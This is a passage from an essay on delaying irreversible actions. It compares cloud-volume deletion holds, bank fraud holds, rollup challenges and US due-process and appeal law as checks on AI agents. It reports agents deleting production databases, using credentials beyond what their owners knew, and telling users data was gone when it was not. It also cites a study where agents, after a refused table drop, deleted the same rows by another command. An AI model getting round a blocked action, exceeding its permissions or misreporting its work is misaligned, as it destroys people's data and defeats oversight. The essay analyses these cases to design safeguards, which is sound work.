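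A "delete now" command would recreate the problem if agents could use it. If an agent told to reinstall OpenClaw gets an error saying the storage limit has been exceeded, it may well delete the old volume permanently, just as the PocketOS agent responded to an error in one place by deleting something in another. Railway could instead stop counting held volumes towards the limit. It would then pay for up to two days of extra storage, and customers could keep working without anyone weakening the hold. Customers who want data deleted quickly for privacy reasons could have a separate route that requires a person to confirm through a channel the agent can't access.

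### Three other holds

Banks and blockchain developers have used delays for very different purposes. The table compares their holds with Railway's.

| Hold | Length | Who can object | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway, deleted volume | 48 hours | Workspace administrators, for any reason | Railway restores the volume |
| UK banks, suspicious payment | At most until the end of the fourth business day after the order | The bank, after asking the payer or others | The bank pays or refuses |
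| Optimistic rollup, claimed result | About seven days | Anyone the system admits as a challenger, usually with a deposit | A program on the main blockchain decides who is right |
| The DAO, stolen funds | 27 days, then a further vote | Nobody had a formal right | Most of the network changed the ledger |

British banks normally have to deliver a payment to the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day, and most online transfers take seconds. Since October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let the payer's bank wait longer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. If a customer orders a payment on Monday, the bank must establish those grounds by the end of Tuesday, and can then hold the payment until no later than the end of Friday. It may hold the payment only for as long as it needs to contact the customer,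 or others such as the police, and decide whether to pay.

The bank must also tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and what it needs from her, unless the law forbids this. It has to cover any interest or charges she incurs because of the delay, which gives it a reason not to hold payments unnecessarily. The hold gives the bank's employee and the customer time to share what they know. The employee may recognise the recipient's account from other frauds, while the customer knows why she is paying. A customer whom a fraudster has persuaded to move her savings to a "safe account" may insist that the payment is genuine, so the bank can still refuse it after hearing her.

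Because the hold depends on suspicion, nearly all payments go through as fast as before, but it also misses ordinary mistakes. If a British user's agent got a digit of an account number wrong, the bank would have no reason to suspect fraud, so these rules would not let it delay the payment. If a fraudster tricked the agent into paying him, the rules would probably apply, but the bank would first have to notice something unusual about the payment.

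**Rollup challenges.** A rollup processes transactions outside a main blockchain, such as Ethereum, and reports the results to it. This is cheaper than having every computer on Ethereum process every transaction. An optimistic rollup accepts a reported result unless someone disproves it within a set period, typically about seven days. Suppose a dishonest operator reports a result that would let him withdraw 500 ether (Ethereum's currency) belonging to others. Anyone with the published transaction data can repeat the calculation and see that the result is wrong.

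Repeating the whole calculation on Ethereum would be too expensive, so many rollups have the operator and the challenger narrow down their dispute. The two sides compare their results halfway through the calculation. If they agree there, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. They keep halving the disputed part until one step is left, which a program on Ethereum runs itself. A calculation with n steps takes about log<sub>2</sub>(n) rounds, so a trillion steps need only about 40. If the challenger is right, the false result never becomes final and the operator loses a deposit. Challengers usually have to post deposits too, which discourages them from delaying correct results.

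A computer can find the error in minutes, but the period lasts seven days so that an honest challenger has time to be heard even if an attacker tries to keep her messages off Ethereum, for instance by bribing those who decide which transactions go in. Users who withdraw money therefore usually have to wait a week. Many avoid this by selling their claim at a small discount to a trader who checks the result himself and pays them at once, so the wait mainly burdens those who can't do the checking.

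A rollup's rules also limit who may challenge a result. Arbitrum, one of the largest rollups, admitted only approved challengers until early 2025, so an outsider who found an error would have had to convince one of them to act. Challengers can contest a result only on the ground that the calculation is wrong. If an agent on a rollup sent its whole balance to a stranger, as Lobster Wilde did on another blockchain, a challenge would fail even if the transfer was obviously a mistake, because the rollup had correctly processed a valid instruction.

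In 2016, thousands of people put ether worth about $150 million into The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum according to members' votes. A member who disagreed with the majority could move their share into a new fund, called a "child DAO". On 17 June, an attacker exploited a flaw in this procedure. The program paid out a share before recording the payment, so the attacker could make it pay the same share repeatedly. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million, into a child DAO.

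The attacker couldn't spend the ether yet, because a child DAO had to stay open for 27 days so that other members could join the split, and after that a payment out of it required a proposal with its own debating period. This gave everyone else about a month to respond, though the designers had not intended it as protection against theft. Volunteers used the same flaw to move much of the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach. Developers first proposed that the computers running Ethereum should refuse to process transactions involving the stolen ether, but dropped the plan when researchers found that it would leave those computers open to attack. On 20 July, most of the network adopted a change to the ledger that moved the ether to a program from which The DAO's members could withdraw their money.

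The delay alone would not have saved the funds, because no rule allowed anyone to cancel the transfer. Ethereum's users had to improvise an authority during the delay, and they disagreed about whether they should. Some argued that the ledger was only trustworthy if nobody could change it, even to reverse a theft. They kept the unaltered version running as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker's transfer still stands. An informal vote of ether holders had supported the change by a wide margin, but the votes represented only a small share of all ether. Nik Pash would have had little hope of a similar rescue for Lobster Wilde's tokens, because the transfer had no delay and few people would agree to rewrite a ledger to recover £185,000.

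### What a working hold needs

A hold does little if an agent can reach the same result faster in another way. Railway's hold now covers the deletion of a volume through the dashboard or API, but not commands run inside a customer's own database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad describes losing the bookings, customer data and financial records of a children's science education business to such a command, which emptied the database but left the volume in place. The customer had read about PocketOS and asked for the same recovery from disaster backups, but was told that Railway protects against the loss of a volume and can't roll back individual commands inside it.

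Kaya and colleagues measured how much such differences matter. They gave small open models ordinary tasks on test databases, such as freeing disk space, without warning them of the dangers, and then tried to recover whatever the agents had destroyed. In the default setup, the four main models lost protected data in 62 of 432 trials on the database system Cassandra and 68 of 432 on ClickHouse. Cassandra automatically takes a snapshot before it drops (deletes) or empties a table, and these snapshots restored the data in all 62 trials. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds but has no such protection for an emptied table or deleted rows. Of the 431 ClickHouse trials the researchers could assess, 17 ended in permanent loss.

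The agents also sometimes got around a blocked command by using another. In one version of the disk space task, the researchers withdrew the permission to drop or empty tables. After a refusal, the agents used a different command to delete rows from the same table in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. These numbers are small, the researchers added the count after the experiment, and the agents faced a ban rather than a delay. But an agent told to free disk space immediately might also try to get around a 48-hour hold. A designer who adds a hold therefore has to find and delay other commands with the same effect.

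A hold has to last long enough for someone to notice the mistake and object. Kaya and colleagues ran their recovery tests seconds after each mistake, so their figures show how much a user could recover by acting almost immediately. ClickHouse's eight-minute window might have closed before Crane raised the alarm, even though he was unusually fast. NetApp, which makes data storage systems, keeps deleted volumes for at least 12 hours by default, which would have been enough for him. But if an agent deletes a company's archive at six on a Friday evening, a 12-hour hold ends early on Saturday morning and Railway's 48-hour hold ends on Sunday evening, both before staff return on Monday. The British payment rules avoid this problem by counting business days. The right length also depends on the harm that waiting causes, which has to be calculated separately.

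People can challenge a held action only if they know about it. Some held actions are hard to miss. When Railway holds a live database for deletion, the customer's website stops working, and users will soon complain. Nobody gets such a signal when an agent deletes a disused archive or a backup, or when a payment is waiting to leave, so the system has to notify someone. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the Railway customer meirelon describes trying to delete a volume that no longer belonged to any service, in August 2026. Each attempt returned a message that the volume was deleted, but it stayed on the list. He tried several more times before he learned that his deletion had worked and the volume was in its 48-hour hold. The success message had not mentioned the hold, and volumes without a service don't appear on the dashboard, so only an email showed that he could still cancel.

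For meirelon, who meant to delete the volume, this was only a nuisance. But an agent would see the same message and could tell its user that the data was gone, as Replit's agent wrongly told Jason Lemkin. A message such as "queued for deletion, restorable until Thursday at 14:00", with instructions for cancelling, would take little effort to add and would prevent this mistake.

Notice also should not depend on the agent's own report. In at least 20% of the trials in which agents caused damage, Kaya and colleagues found no usable account of it, mostly because the agent had reached its step limit before it could write one. The service that carries out the action is better placed to notify people because it has a record of what it has queued. It should also choose the channel with care, because many users let agents sort their email, and an agent that files a restoration link under "routine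 notifications" can defeat the hold without touching the database.

The person who gets the notice has to be able to tell whether the action is a mistake. This is hard when a volume has a name like "postgres-volume-vnwG", which antjanlaban deleted after confusing it with another. Someone who sees only that name could make the same mistake. The notice would be more useful if it included which service had used the volume, how much data it held and when that data last changed. The reader could then tell a week-old test volume from a production database that a customer wrote to a minute ago.

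The narrower the question, the easier it is to find someone competent to answer it. A rollup challenge is only about whether a calculation is correct, so a stranger with a computer can settle it. But a company's own staff have to judge whether it still needs a database. Railway's support team could see that a deletion was pending, but not whether the customer had intended it.

A holding period needs a working way to cancel the action. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* describes a Railway customer who knew that a volume was in its 48-hour hold and tried to recover the data by reattaching the volume to a service. This failed because Railway freezes held volumes, and the customer lost some development data. The correct method was to use the link in the administrators' email. In *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, egartei5 describes a more dangerous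 case. After an accidental deletion, he reconnected the production volume and the website worked again, but the deletion was still scheduled for 12 August. The problem would have looked solved until the database disappeared a second time. He noticed the date and asked Railway to cancel, and the support bot referred him to the emailed link.

The danger of a hold, on Railway as on a rollup, is that the action becomes final if nobody does anything, whereas an approval prompt stops the action until someone agrees to it. Holds demand less attention than prompts, because the agent can carry on with other work and people only have to step in when something is wrong. But they offer no protection if the person with the link is away. A service could reduce this risk by automatically cancelling a deletion when someone starts using the volume again, since that is good evidence that they want to keep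 it.

Even then, only some of the people affected could cancel. If Railway's hold had applied to PocketOS's database, the deletion would have stayed open to challenge for two days, but only PocketOS, whose agent had ordered it, would have received the restoration link. The rental firms whose bookings were on the volume would have had to reach Crane by phone, and the people who had booked the cars would probably not have known that PocketOS existed.

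## When must a hearing come before the loss?

Railway was free to decide whether its customers got 48 hours to cancel a deletion, but the US Constitution sometimes requires government bodies to give a person a hearing before they take something from her. The courts have spent decades working out when a hearing is required.

The obligation to hold a hearing comes from the Due Process Clauses of the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which forbid the federal government and the states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Property includes a benefit or a job that the law entitles a person to keep unless the government has good cause to end it. The government must give her some kind of hearing before she loses it permanently, but it can sometimes take it away temporarily and hold the hearing afterwards. Whether the Constitution requires a hearing before even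 a temporary loss, called a pre-deprivation hearing, depends largely on what would happen to her while she waited for a later one.

### Welfare and disability benefits

Twenty New Yorkers on welfare brought the lawsuits that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Officials had stopped their payments, or were about to, without hearing them first. One plaintiff, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments because he refused counselling for drug addiction, although he said he didn't use drugs.

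After the suits began, the city introduced a procedure. A caseworker who doubted that someone was still eligible first had to discuss it with them. If a supervisor shared the doubts, the recipient got a letter giving the reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file. She could add a written statement but could not appear in person. If the official upheld the decision, the payments stopped at once. The recipient could then request a full hearing before an independent state officer, and if she won, she got everything the city had wrongly withheld.

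The city could therefore fully reverse its mistake, at least in its own accounts. The Supreme Court nevertheless required a hearing before the payments stopped, because an eligible person might otherwise lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". Losing the payments also makes it harder to win them back on appeal, because someone who has to look for food and shelter is less able to fight the welfare office.

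*The Constitutional Minimum for the Termination of Welfare Benefits*, a comment in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes a mother of four whose benefits New York officials cut off after her landlady wrongly told them that her husband visited every night. She waited four months for the hearing she requested. By then the family had lost their apartment for not paying the rent and had moved in with her sister, who was also on welfare and had nine children. The woman's own children had lost weight and become ill. Here t<sub>r</sub>, the time for appeal and review, was four months, and the point of commitment was the eviction, which back payments could not undo, though they could restore her income.

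*Goldberg* also settled what the earlier hearing had to include. The recipient had to be able to speak in person, because many recipients couldn't write effectively and nobody can use a written statement to respond to whatever the official seems to doubt. She could question witnesses against her, such as the landlady, and bring a lawyer at her own expense. An official who had taken part in the decision could not judge it.

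The Court accepted that this protection would cost the government money it probably couldn't recover, because recipients who lost at the hearing would probably be unable to repay the benefits they had received in the meantime. It suggested that the city could limit the expense by holding hearings promptly. Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to go on paying even people who had deliberately defrauded it. Either the recipient or the government could suffer a loss that no later decision would repair, and the majority in effect placed that risk on the government, which could better afford it.

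Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c*, 1976), the Court decided the other way about disability benefits. George Eldridge had received these benefits since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that he no longer seemed disabled. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine and that the agency already had enough evidence. The agency disagreed, and his benefits ended. He could still have had a full hearing, but claimants then waited more than a year after the cut-off for a decision.

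Courts still use the test the justices set out in this case. They weigh the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistaken deprivation under the existing procedure, and how much another safeguard would reduce it; and the government's interest, including the safeguard's cost. The length of the wait affects the first factor, since losing an income for a year is worse than losing it for a week.

Under this test, Eldridge's written reply was enough before the agency cut off his benefits, and the full hearing could come later. Disability benefits don't depend on need, so a recipient may have savings or a working spouse, and he can apply for welfare if he has neither. The decision usually depends on doctors' reports, which an official can assess on paper. Even so, before the cut-off the agency told Eldridge its reasons, offered him access to his file and gave him a chance to answer.

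This reasoning's weakness is that it relies on averages. The Court said that the rules should reflect typical cases rather than rare exceptions, and Eldridge may have been an exception. Justice Brennan noted in dissent that the family had reportedly lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to creditors, and were sleeping in one bed. The year's wait could do them as much lasting damage as it could do a family on welfare.

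The parties also disagreed about how often officials were wrong. One side pointed out that 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions were reversed in the claimant's favour, and the other replied that the overall reversal rate was only 3.3%. The Court gave neither figure much weight because claimants could add new evidence at any stage, so a reversal didn't show that the first decision had been wrong on the evidence then available. Estimates of an AI agent's error rate based on appeals will have a similar problem, and will also leave out people who were wrongly treated but never appealed.

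### A cut-off and a dismissal

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978) began with a computer billing error. Willie and Mary Craft had bought a former duplex that still had two sets of gas and electricity meters, so the city's utility sent them two bills a month. A contractor they hired to combine the meters did it incorrectly, and the second bill kept coming. Within about a year, the utility cut them off five times for not paying.

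Mary Craft missed work several times to visit the utility's offices, where nobody could explain the second bill or tell her who could. The utility said it had staff who settled disputes, and it had handled 33,000 complaints about high bills in 1973 alone. But it had never sent customers a description of the procedure. Its "final notice" only told them to pay by a certain date or lose their service.

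The utility could reconnect a house at any time, so a cut-off was technically easy to undo. But the Supreme Court called the loss of essential services for any appreciable time "a uniquely final deprivation", because even a short period without heat or water can endanger health. Restoring service later does not undo harm already suffered. The Court also considered the risk of error significant, given the utility's "necessary reliance on computers".

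In Memphis Light v. Craft, the Supreme Court required the utility to tell customers how to dispute a bill and let them meet with an employee who could correct it before cutting off service. At least 30 days normally passed between the bill and the cut-off, so the meeting didn't have to delay it. The Court didn't consider a lawsuit an adequate substitute, because few people would hire a lawyer over a sum as small as the $35 credit that the trial court recommended for the Crafts. Justice Stevens argued in dissent that a homeowner doesn't need instructions for complaining about a bill, and could pay it and claim a refund. The majority replied that some customers can't afford to pay a bill they don't owe.

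If an agency puts a chatbot on its complaints line, it matters whether the chatbot can correct mistakes. A customer is in the same position as Mary Craft if the chatbot explains the second bill perfectly but can't cancel it or pass the complaint to someone who can.

A person can lose a job more quickly than she can find another. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill*, Justice White (1985) considered two public employees who had been dismissed without a chance to respond. James Loudermill, a security guard, had written on his application that he had never been convicted of a felony. Eleven months later, the school board discovered a conviction for grand larceny and dismissed him by letter. At a hearing almost three months after that, he said he had thought the offence was a misdemeanour. The referee recommended reinstating him, but the appeals commission upheld the dismissal. Richard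 Donnelly, a bus mechanic, lost his job because he failed an eye test. The commission reinstated him after a long dispute, but without back pay.

The Court required a short hearing before dismissal and a full one after it. Beforehand, the employer has to tell the employee the charges, explain the evidence and let him answer in person or in writing. The employer then only has to decide whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that the charges are true and justify dismissal. White called this "an initial check against mistaken decisions". Witnesses and a thorough examination of the facts can wait for the later hearing. The Court didn't consider nine months too long in itself for that stage.

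The short hearing can help even when the facts are clear. Loudermill did have a felony conviction, but the board might have believed his explanation and kept him. After a dismissal, an appeals body may consider only whether the employer was entitled to dismiss, so an employee who wasn't heard beforehand can lose his only real chance to ask for leniency. An employer that thinks it dangerous to keep someone at work during this process can suspend him with pay, which removes the danger at once and preserves his income. Similarly, an agency could have its AI agent freeze a suspicious record instead of deleting it, where freezing does no harm.

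### Where later review was enough

In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city officials wanted to seize and destroy poultry they considered unfit to eat. The storage company argued that it should get a hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed because people might fall ill before a hearing was over, and the owner could still sue for the value of the poultry if the officials were wrong. In *Goldberg*, the Court cited this as an example of the government acting first because the public was in danger and the private interest mattered less.

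Destroying food is as irreversible as anything an AI agent can do, but money could compensate the owner for lost poultry better than it could compensate someone who had eaten bad chicken. It is less clear why officials had to destroy the poultry before a hearing. The company said the poultry would keep for three months in cold storage, which would have left ample time for one. The Court let the legislature decide whether destruction could come first. Today the company's argument looks stronger than the Court's answer, at least where officials can reliably keep the goods off the market until the hearing.

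*Ingraham v. Wright* (1977) is harder to reconcile with the idea that irreversible losses require a hearing first. Teachers in a Florida school had beaten pupils with a wooden paddle, one so severely that he needed medical treatment. The Supreme Court accepted that paddling affected the pupils' liberty, but it required no hearing beforehand. As the Court explained a year later in *Memphis Light*, it considered the risk of a groundless paddling "typically insignificant". The teacher usually sees the misbehaviour, other pupils and teachers see the punishment, and parents are likely to protest if it is unreasonable. A pupil could also sue over excessive punishment.

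Justice White objected in dissent that a later proceeding can't undo pain, and that a few minutes' conversation beforehand would prevent some mistakes. He seems right about the pain, and the conversation would have been a very small burden. But the decision shows that American law does not guarantee a prior hearing just because a loss is irreversible. If judges think mistakes are rare enough, they may accept a permanent loss with only a claim for damages afterwards.

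Little of the majority's reasoning applies to AI agents. A teacher sees a pupil misbehave, but an agent that closes a benefits case may have read only a mismatched database entry. No one else sees the agent close the case, and the recipient's family can't protest until they hear about it.

The Court also accepts a later hearing if the person has already had a fair one on the same facts. In another case that *Memphis Light* cites, Illinois could revoke a driving licence for repeated traffic offences without a new hearing, because the driver had been able to contest each conviction in court. An agent that only carries out a court's final order is in a similar position, as long as it has the right order and the right person.

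*Parratt v. Taylor* (1981) rests on yet another reason, that a state can hardly hold a hearing before a loss nobody decided to cause. Nebraska prison staff lost hobby materials worth $23.50 that a prisoner had ordered by mail, after failing to follow the normal procedure for deliveries. Justice Rehnquist wrote for the Court that the prisoner had not shown a violation of due process, because the loss came from an unauthorised failure to follow the state's procedure and Nebraska let him claim full compensation afterwards. The Court later applied the same rule to a guard accused of deliberately destroying a prisoner's belongings, since the state also can't schedule a hearing before an employee secretly breaks its rules.

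### A patient who thought he was in heaven

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Zinermon v. Burch* (1990) limits this rule. In December 1981, someone found Darrell Burch wandering along a Florida highway, bruised and disoriented. He told staff at a mental health centre that he was in heaven. They had him sign forms consenting to treatment, and three days later he signed more forms requesting admission to a state hospital. He stayed there for 149 days, until May 1982, without a hearing or a lawyer.

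Florida law allowed voluntary admission only for patients who could give informed consent. For other long-term patients it required notice, a lawyer, an independent medical examination and a hearing before a judge. Burch accused the hospital staff of bypassing these protections by treating his signature as consent. The staff relied on *Parratt* to argue that, if they had broken Florida's rules, the state could not have predicted it and Burch could sue them for wrongful confinement afterwards.

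Five of the nine justices disagreed. They considered it foreseeable that some people who ask for psychiatric treatment can't give informed consent, and that staff may accept their signatures without question. The mistake would also happen at a predictable moment, when the patient receives the forms. The Court did not regard the staff's conduct as "unauthorized" in the sense of *Parratt*, because Florida had given them the power to confine patients and the duty to start the hearing procedure for those who couldn't consent.

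Justice O'Connor (1990), dissenting in *Zinermon v. Burch*, thought *Parratt* should have decided the case, because the staff had departed from Florida's rules and the state could not have known that they would. Burch's claim had never gone to trial, so the majority decided only that *Parratt* did not automatically defeat it. The Court did not decide whether the staff had done what he accused them of, or exactly which safeguards the Constitution requires when a hospital admits a patient.

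Officials can foresee more as they learn from mistakes. In August 1983, after Burch had left, a state committee warned the hospital that it was very likely asking medicated patients to make decisions when they weren't competent. After that warning, the hospital could hardly have claimed that the next such admission was unforeseeable.

### An agent closes a benefits case

Suppose a state welfare agency lets an AI agent handle annual renewals. The agent reads letters, checks other databases, updates files and can close cases. The agency's rules follow *Goldberg*, so recipients must get notice and the chance of a hearing before their payments stop. The agent confuses a recipient with a woman of the same name who has moved to another state, and closes the recipient's case without sending the notice. She finds out on the first of the month, when no money arrives. Six weeks later, the agency reopens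 the case and pays her in full, but by then she has lost her apartment.

She wants to sue under section 1983, a federal statute that lets people sue officials who violate their constitutional rights. The agency's lawyers say *Parratt* rules this out. They argue that the agent broke the agency's rules, just as the prison staff had broken theirs, and that no official knew beforehand that it would. The agency could not have held a hearing first, because no one intended to close her case. The agent may have handled thousands of renewals correctly, and even its developer could not have predicted which one it would get wrong. The agency also gave her a remedy by reopening her case and repaying her. If every slip of this kind violated the Constitution, federal courts would have to hear a great many cases about clerical errors.

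Her lawyer relies on *Zinermon*. The hospital didn't know that Burch would be unable to consent, but it could expect that some patient would be. If the agent handles 50,000 renewals a year and wrongly closes 0.2% of them, the agency should expect about 100 wrongful closures, even if it can't predict whose cases they will be. The agency also gave the agent the power to close cases, as Florida had given hospital staff the power to admit patients. The agent's violation of a rule doesn't settle the matter, because the hospital staff had allegedly violated one too.

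The recipient has the stronger argument because the welfare agency could have put a check at the point where the loss occurs. The agent must issue a command to close her case, and the agency's software could refuse that command unless it had a record that the notice went out, she had time to respond, and any hearing she requested was over. The agency wouldn't have to predict which case the agent would get wrong. The number of cases alone doesn't settle the question, since a prison that handles thousands of parcels can also expect to lose some, and *Parratt* still applied. But the prison had no moment at which it could have stopped to hear the prisoner, because nobody gives an instruction to lose a parcel.

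The agency's argument is stronger if it never gave the agent the power to close cases. Suppose the agent had permission only to read files, but found an administrator's password in one and used it to close the case. The agency could then say that it had not authorised any closures and had no reason to put a check there. But PocketOS's agent did something similar with a token whose powers its owner didn't know about, and each published incident weakens this defence. An official who stores passwords where an agent can read them can no longer plausibly claim that nobody could have imagined the result.

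If the agent instead did exactly what the agency had set it up to do, such as treating an unanswered letter as a withdrawal and closing the case immediately, *Parratt* would not apply, because nobody departed from the procedure. As the Court explains in *Zinermon*, the plaintiff in *Logan v. Zimmerman Brush Co.* (1982) challenged an "established state procedure" that itself destroyed his claim, rather than an official's mistake in applying state law. Losses caused by the procedure itself are more likely with software than with human staff, because a faulty instruction can make an agent skip a notice in every similar case, rather than just once as a careless clerk might.

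The recipient may find it hard to tell which of these things happened, because she sees only that her money has stopped. To find out, she would need the agent's instructions, its permissions and records of similar cases, most of which the agency or its supplier holds. An agency that keeps poor records could therefore make a systematic fault look like a one-off mistake.

It is also less clear whom she could sue. Burch sued the physicians and staff who had admitted him. An AI agent is not a person under section 1983, and courts don't hold officials liable under that statute merely because someone below them broke the law. She would probably have to show that particular officials were personally at fault, for instance by letting the agent close cases without any check that it had sent the notice. The Supreme Court has not yet decided how *Parratt* and *Zinermon* apply to AI agents.

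### Would a hearing fit an agent's pace?

The agency could give people a hearing before closing their cases and still keep most of the time that the agent saves. The agent could review the file in seconds and draft the letter, and the case would stay open until the recipient answered or the deadline passed. An agent can also collect the evidence for the official who holds the hearing, which lowers the cost of each hearing. Because that cost counts as part of the government's interest under *Mathews*, an agency that uses agents has less reason to say that it can't afford prior hearings. But the total cost could still rise if the agent proposes far more closures than the old staff did.

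The agency also could not have the same agent judge the recipient's objection, because *Goldberg* bars anyone who took part in a decision from reviewing it. A second copy of the same model has not literally taken part, but it may well confuse the two women for the same reason. An official who can compare their dates of birth would be a better check, provided he reads the file and not just the agent's summary.

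Some of the 2026 scholarship on contesting AI is compatible with these cases but leaves the timing of review open. The agency might claim that it gave the recipient Abiri's "credible second look" when it reopened her case after six weeks, but under *Goldberg*, the lack of a prior hearing would still be a violation. Huang and Grote consider a serious possibility of error enough for a review. *Loudermill* requires less before the loss, since an employee gets to respond without first showing that the employer has probably made a mistake. This lower threshold helps the recipient, who can't show that the agent mixed up two names until someone tells her that it relied on the other woman's file.

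### Private firms

These duties bind only government, because the Fourteenth Amendment limits "the actions of government" (*Memphis Light*). The Crafts could rely on it because the city of Memphis owned their utility, but customers of a privately owned power company usually can't rely on it. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), the Supreme Court held that such a company had not acted as the state when it cut off a customer, even though the state regulated it heavily and had allowed it at least a partial monopoly.

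So the user whose agent sent $1,000 to a stranger has no constitutional right to a hearing from her bank, and Railway's customers have none before Railway deletes a volume. A warehouse worker whose private employer lets an agent dismiss him can't rely on *Loudermill*. Any right these people have to an earlier warning must come from a statute, a contract or the company's own rules. But a welfare agency that buys its agent from a private supplier keeps its duties, because the agency is still the one stopping the payments.

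Even against the government, not everyone harmed by a decision has a right to a hearing beforehand. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), officials withdrew a nursing home's approval for public funding, which meant that many of its elderly residents would have to move. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no constitutional right to a hearing first, because the decision was about the home and affected them only indirectly. If the welfare agency's agent wrongly removed a nursing home from its list of approved providers, the home might be entitled to object before the funding stopped, but its residents would have to rely on the home to do so.

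## When does an appeal stop the action until it is decided?

A person who loses a hearing, or never had a right to one, can often still appeal, but the authority may be free to carry out its decision in the meantime. If it demolishes a house while the appeal is pending, the owner can win after the house is already gone. Suspensive effect is the rule that filing an appeal stops the contested action until the appeal is decided.

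The rule relaxes the condition that discovery and review must both be over before the point of commitment (t<sub>d</sub> + t<sub>r</sub> < t<sub>c</sub>). If filing stops the action automatically, the affected person only has to file in time. With t<sub>f</sub> as the time she needs to prepare and file the appeal, the condition becomes

t<sub>d</sub> + t<sub>f</sub> < t<sub>c</sub>.

The review can then take a year without becoming pointless. In other systems only a court can order the stop, and she also has to wait for the court to rule on that request, which takes a further time t<sub>s</sub>:

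t<sub>d</sub> + t<sub>f</sub> + t<sub>s</sub> < t<sub>c</sub>.

### Germany's automatic rule

Under Section 80 of Germany's code of administrative court procedure, an appeal stops the action by default. In the English translation on Legislationline, both an objection to the authority and a later lawsuit against its decision have suspensive effect. If a city orders a homeowner to demolish a garden house it considers illegal, she normally has a month to object, and the city has to wait if she does. She doesn't first have to show that she will probably win or that the demolition would harm her.

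The code makes exceptions for taxes and other public charges, for police orders that can't wait, and for cases listed in other statutes, such as third parties' objections to decisions about investments or jobs. The version in force in 2026 adds third parties' objections to permits for federal transport routes and mobile phone networks (Lower Saxony Interior Ministry, 2026). The exceptions cover both actions that can be reversed, such as a tax the state can refund, and actions that may cause permanent loss, such as an urgent police order.

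An authority can also order immediate execution itself, if the public interest or a party's overriding interest requires it. This exception could easily become the norm, so the code adds two checks. The authority has to explain in writing why it can't wait, unless it is taking an emergency measure against a danger to life, health or property, for example. The homeowner can also ask a court to restore the suspensive effect, even before she sues. In urgent cases the presiding judge can decide alone. If the city has already acted, the court can order it to reverse what it did, but that can't undo the loss of the garden house if the city has demolished it.

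For certain large projects, a court that weighs the consequences of going ahead should usually stop only the measures that threaten irreversible harm. It might let a developer survey a site and deliver pipes, but not cut down the old trees. If the first court dismisses the lawsuit, a stop normally lapses three months after the deadline for giving reasons for a further appeal.

French administrative law has the opposite default. Under the Conseil d'État's *Code of Administrative Justice* (2014), a court challenge does not suspend the contested decision unless the court orders a suspension or a special law provides for one.

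### What counts as irreparable harm?

In the United States, someone who wants to stop an action before trial usually asks for a preliminary injunction. She must show that she is likely to win, that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours her, and that the injunction is in the public interest. The Supreme Court stated this test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), a dispute over naval sonar.

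Environmental groups wanted the Navy to restrict its use of sonar in training off southern California because, they said, it injured whales and other marine mammals. A trial court ordered six restrictions, including one that made ships switch off their sonar if a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The appeals court calculated from the Navy's figures that the exercises would cause 564 physical injuries and 170,000 disturbances of the animals' behaviour. It upheld the order, reasoning that because the groups had a strong case, they needed to show only a possibility of irreparable harm.

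The Supreme Court held that irreparable harm has to be likely. It didn't decide whether the groups had met that standard, but it lifted the two restrictions the Navy had contested because it thought badly trained crews would endanger the fleet. Likely irreparable harm is therefore necessary for an injunction but doesn't guarantee one. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, preferred a sliding scale that would let a plaintiff with a very strong case get an injunction when harm was less likely.

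*An Empirical Look at Preliminary Injunctions* (2017) explains that harm is irreparable if the plaintiff has no adequate remedy later, which usually means that money can't make up for it. An irreversible action can therefore cause harm that is still reparable. The $1,000 payment to a stranger may be irreversible, but a bank or provider that was liable for the loss could pay the user back. The harm from the disclosure of a patient's test results is harder to measure in money, so a court is more likely to consider it irreparable.

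### Deported within the hour

Deportation is a hard case for both systems, because a person who wins an appeal from abroad may already have suffered the harm she warned of. Even Germany departs from its default of suspending a challenged decision. According to LawEuro's *Chapter 9. Court proceedings. Asylum Act (Germany)*, a lawsuit suspends an asylum decision only in listed cases, and some applicants have just one week to sue.

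In *Gebremedhin v. France* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights held that someone with real reason to fear torture or ill-treatment at the destination must have a remedy that automatically suspends removal. French officials had held an asylum seeker in an airport waiting area since 1 July 2005 and did not let him enter the country until 20 July. He could apply to a judge for urgent cases, but France could lawfully deport him before the judge ruled, according to the Court's press release. ECRE's *Gebremedhin (Gaberamadhien) v France*, a summary by a network of refugee organisations, notes that it was not enough for officials to wait "in practice". Officials who usually wait can still make an exception, which leaves the person they deport without protection.

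*De Souza Ribeiro v. France* shows that an action can be carried out before a judge rules if the appeal does not suspend it. A Brazilian man had lived with his family in French Guiana, an overseas part of France, since 1988. On 25 January 2007, he was stopped at a road check, according to ECRE's *De Souza Ribeiro v France [GC]*. The next day he asked a court to review the order for his removal. The authorities deported him less than an hour later, before any judge had ruled, according to a separate opinion in the case on Lexploria. Elsewhere in France he could have brought an appeal within 48 hours that suspended his removal, but the statute quoted on lagen.nu did not allow this in French Guiana.

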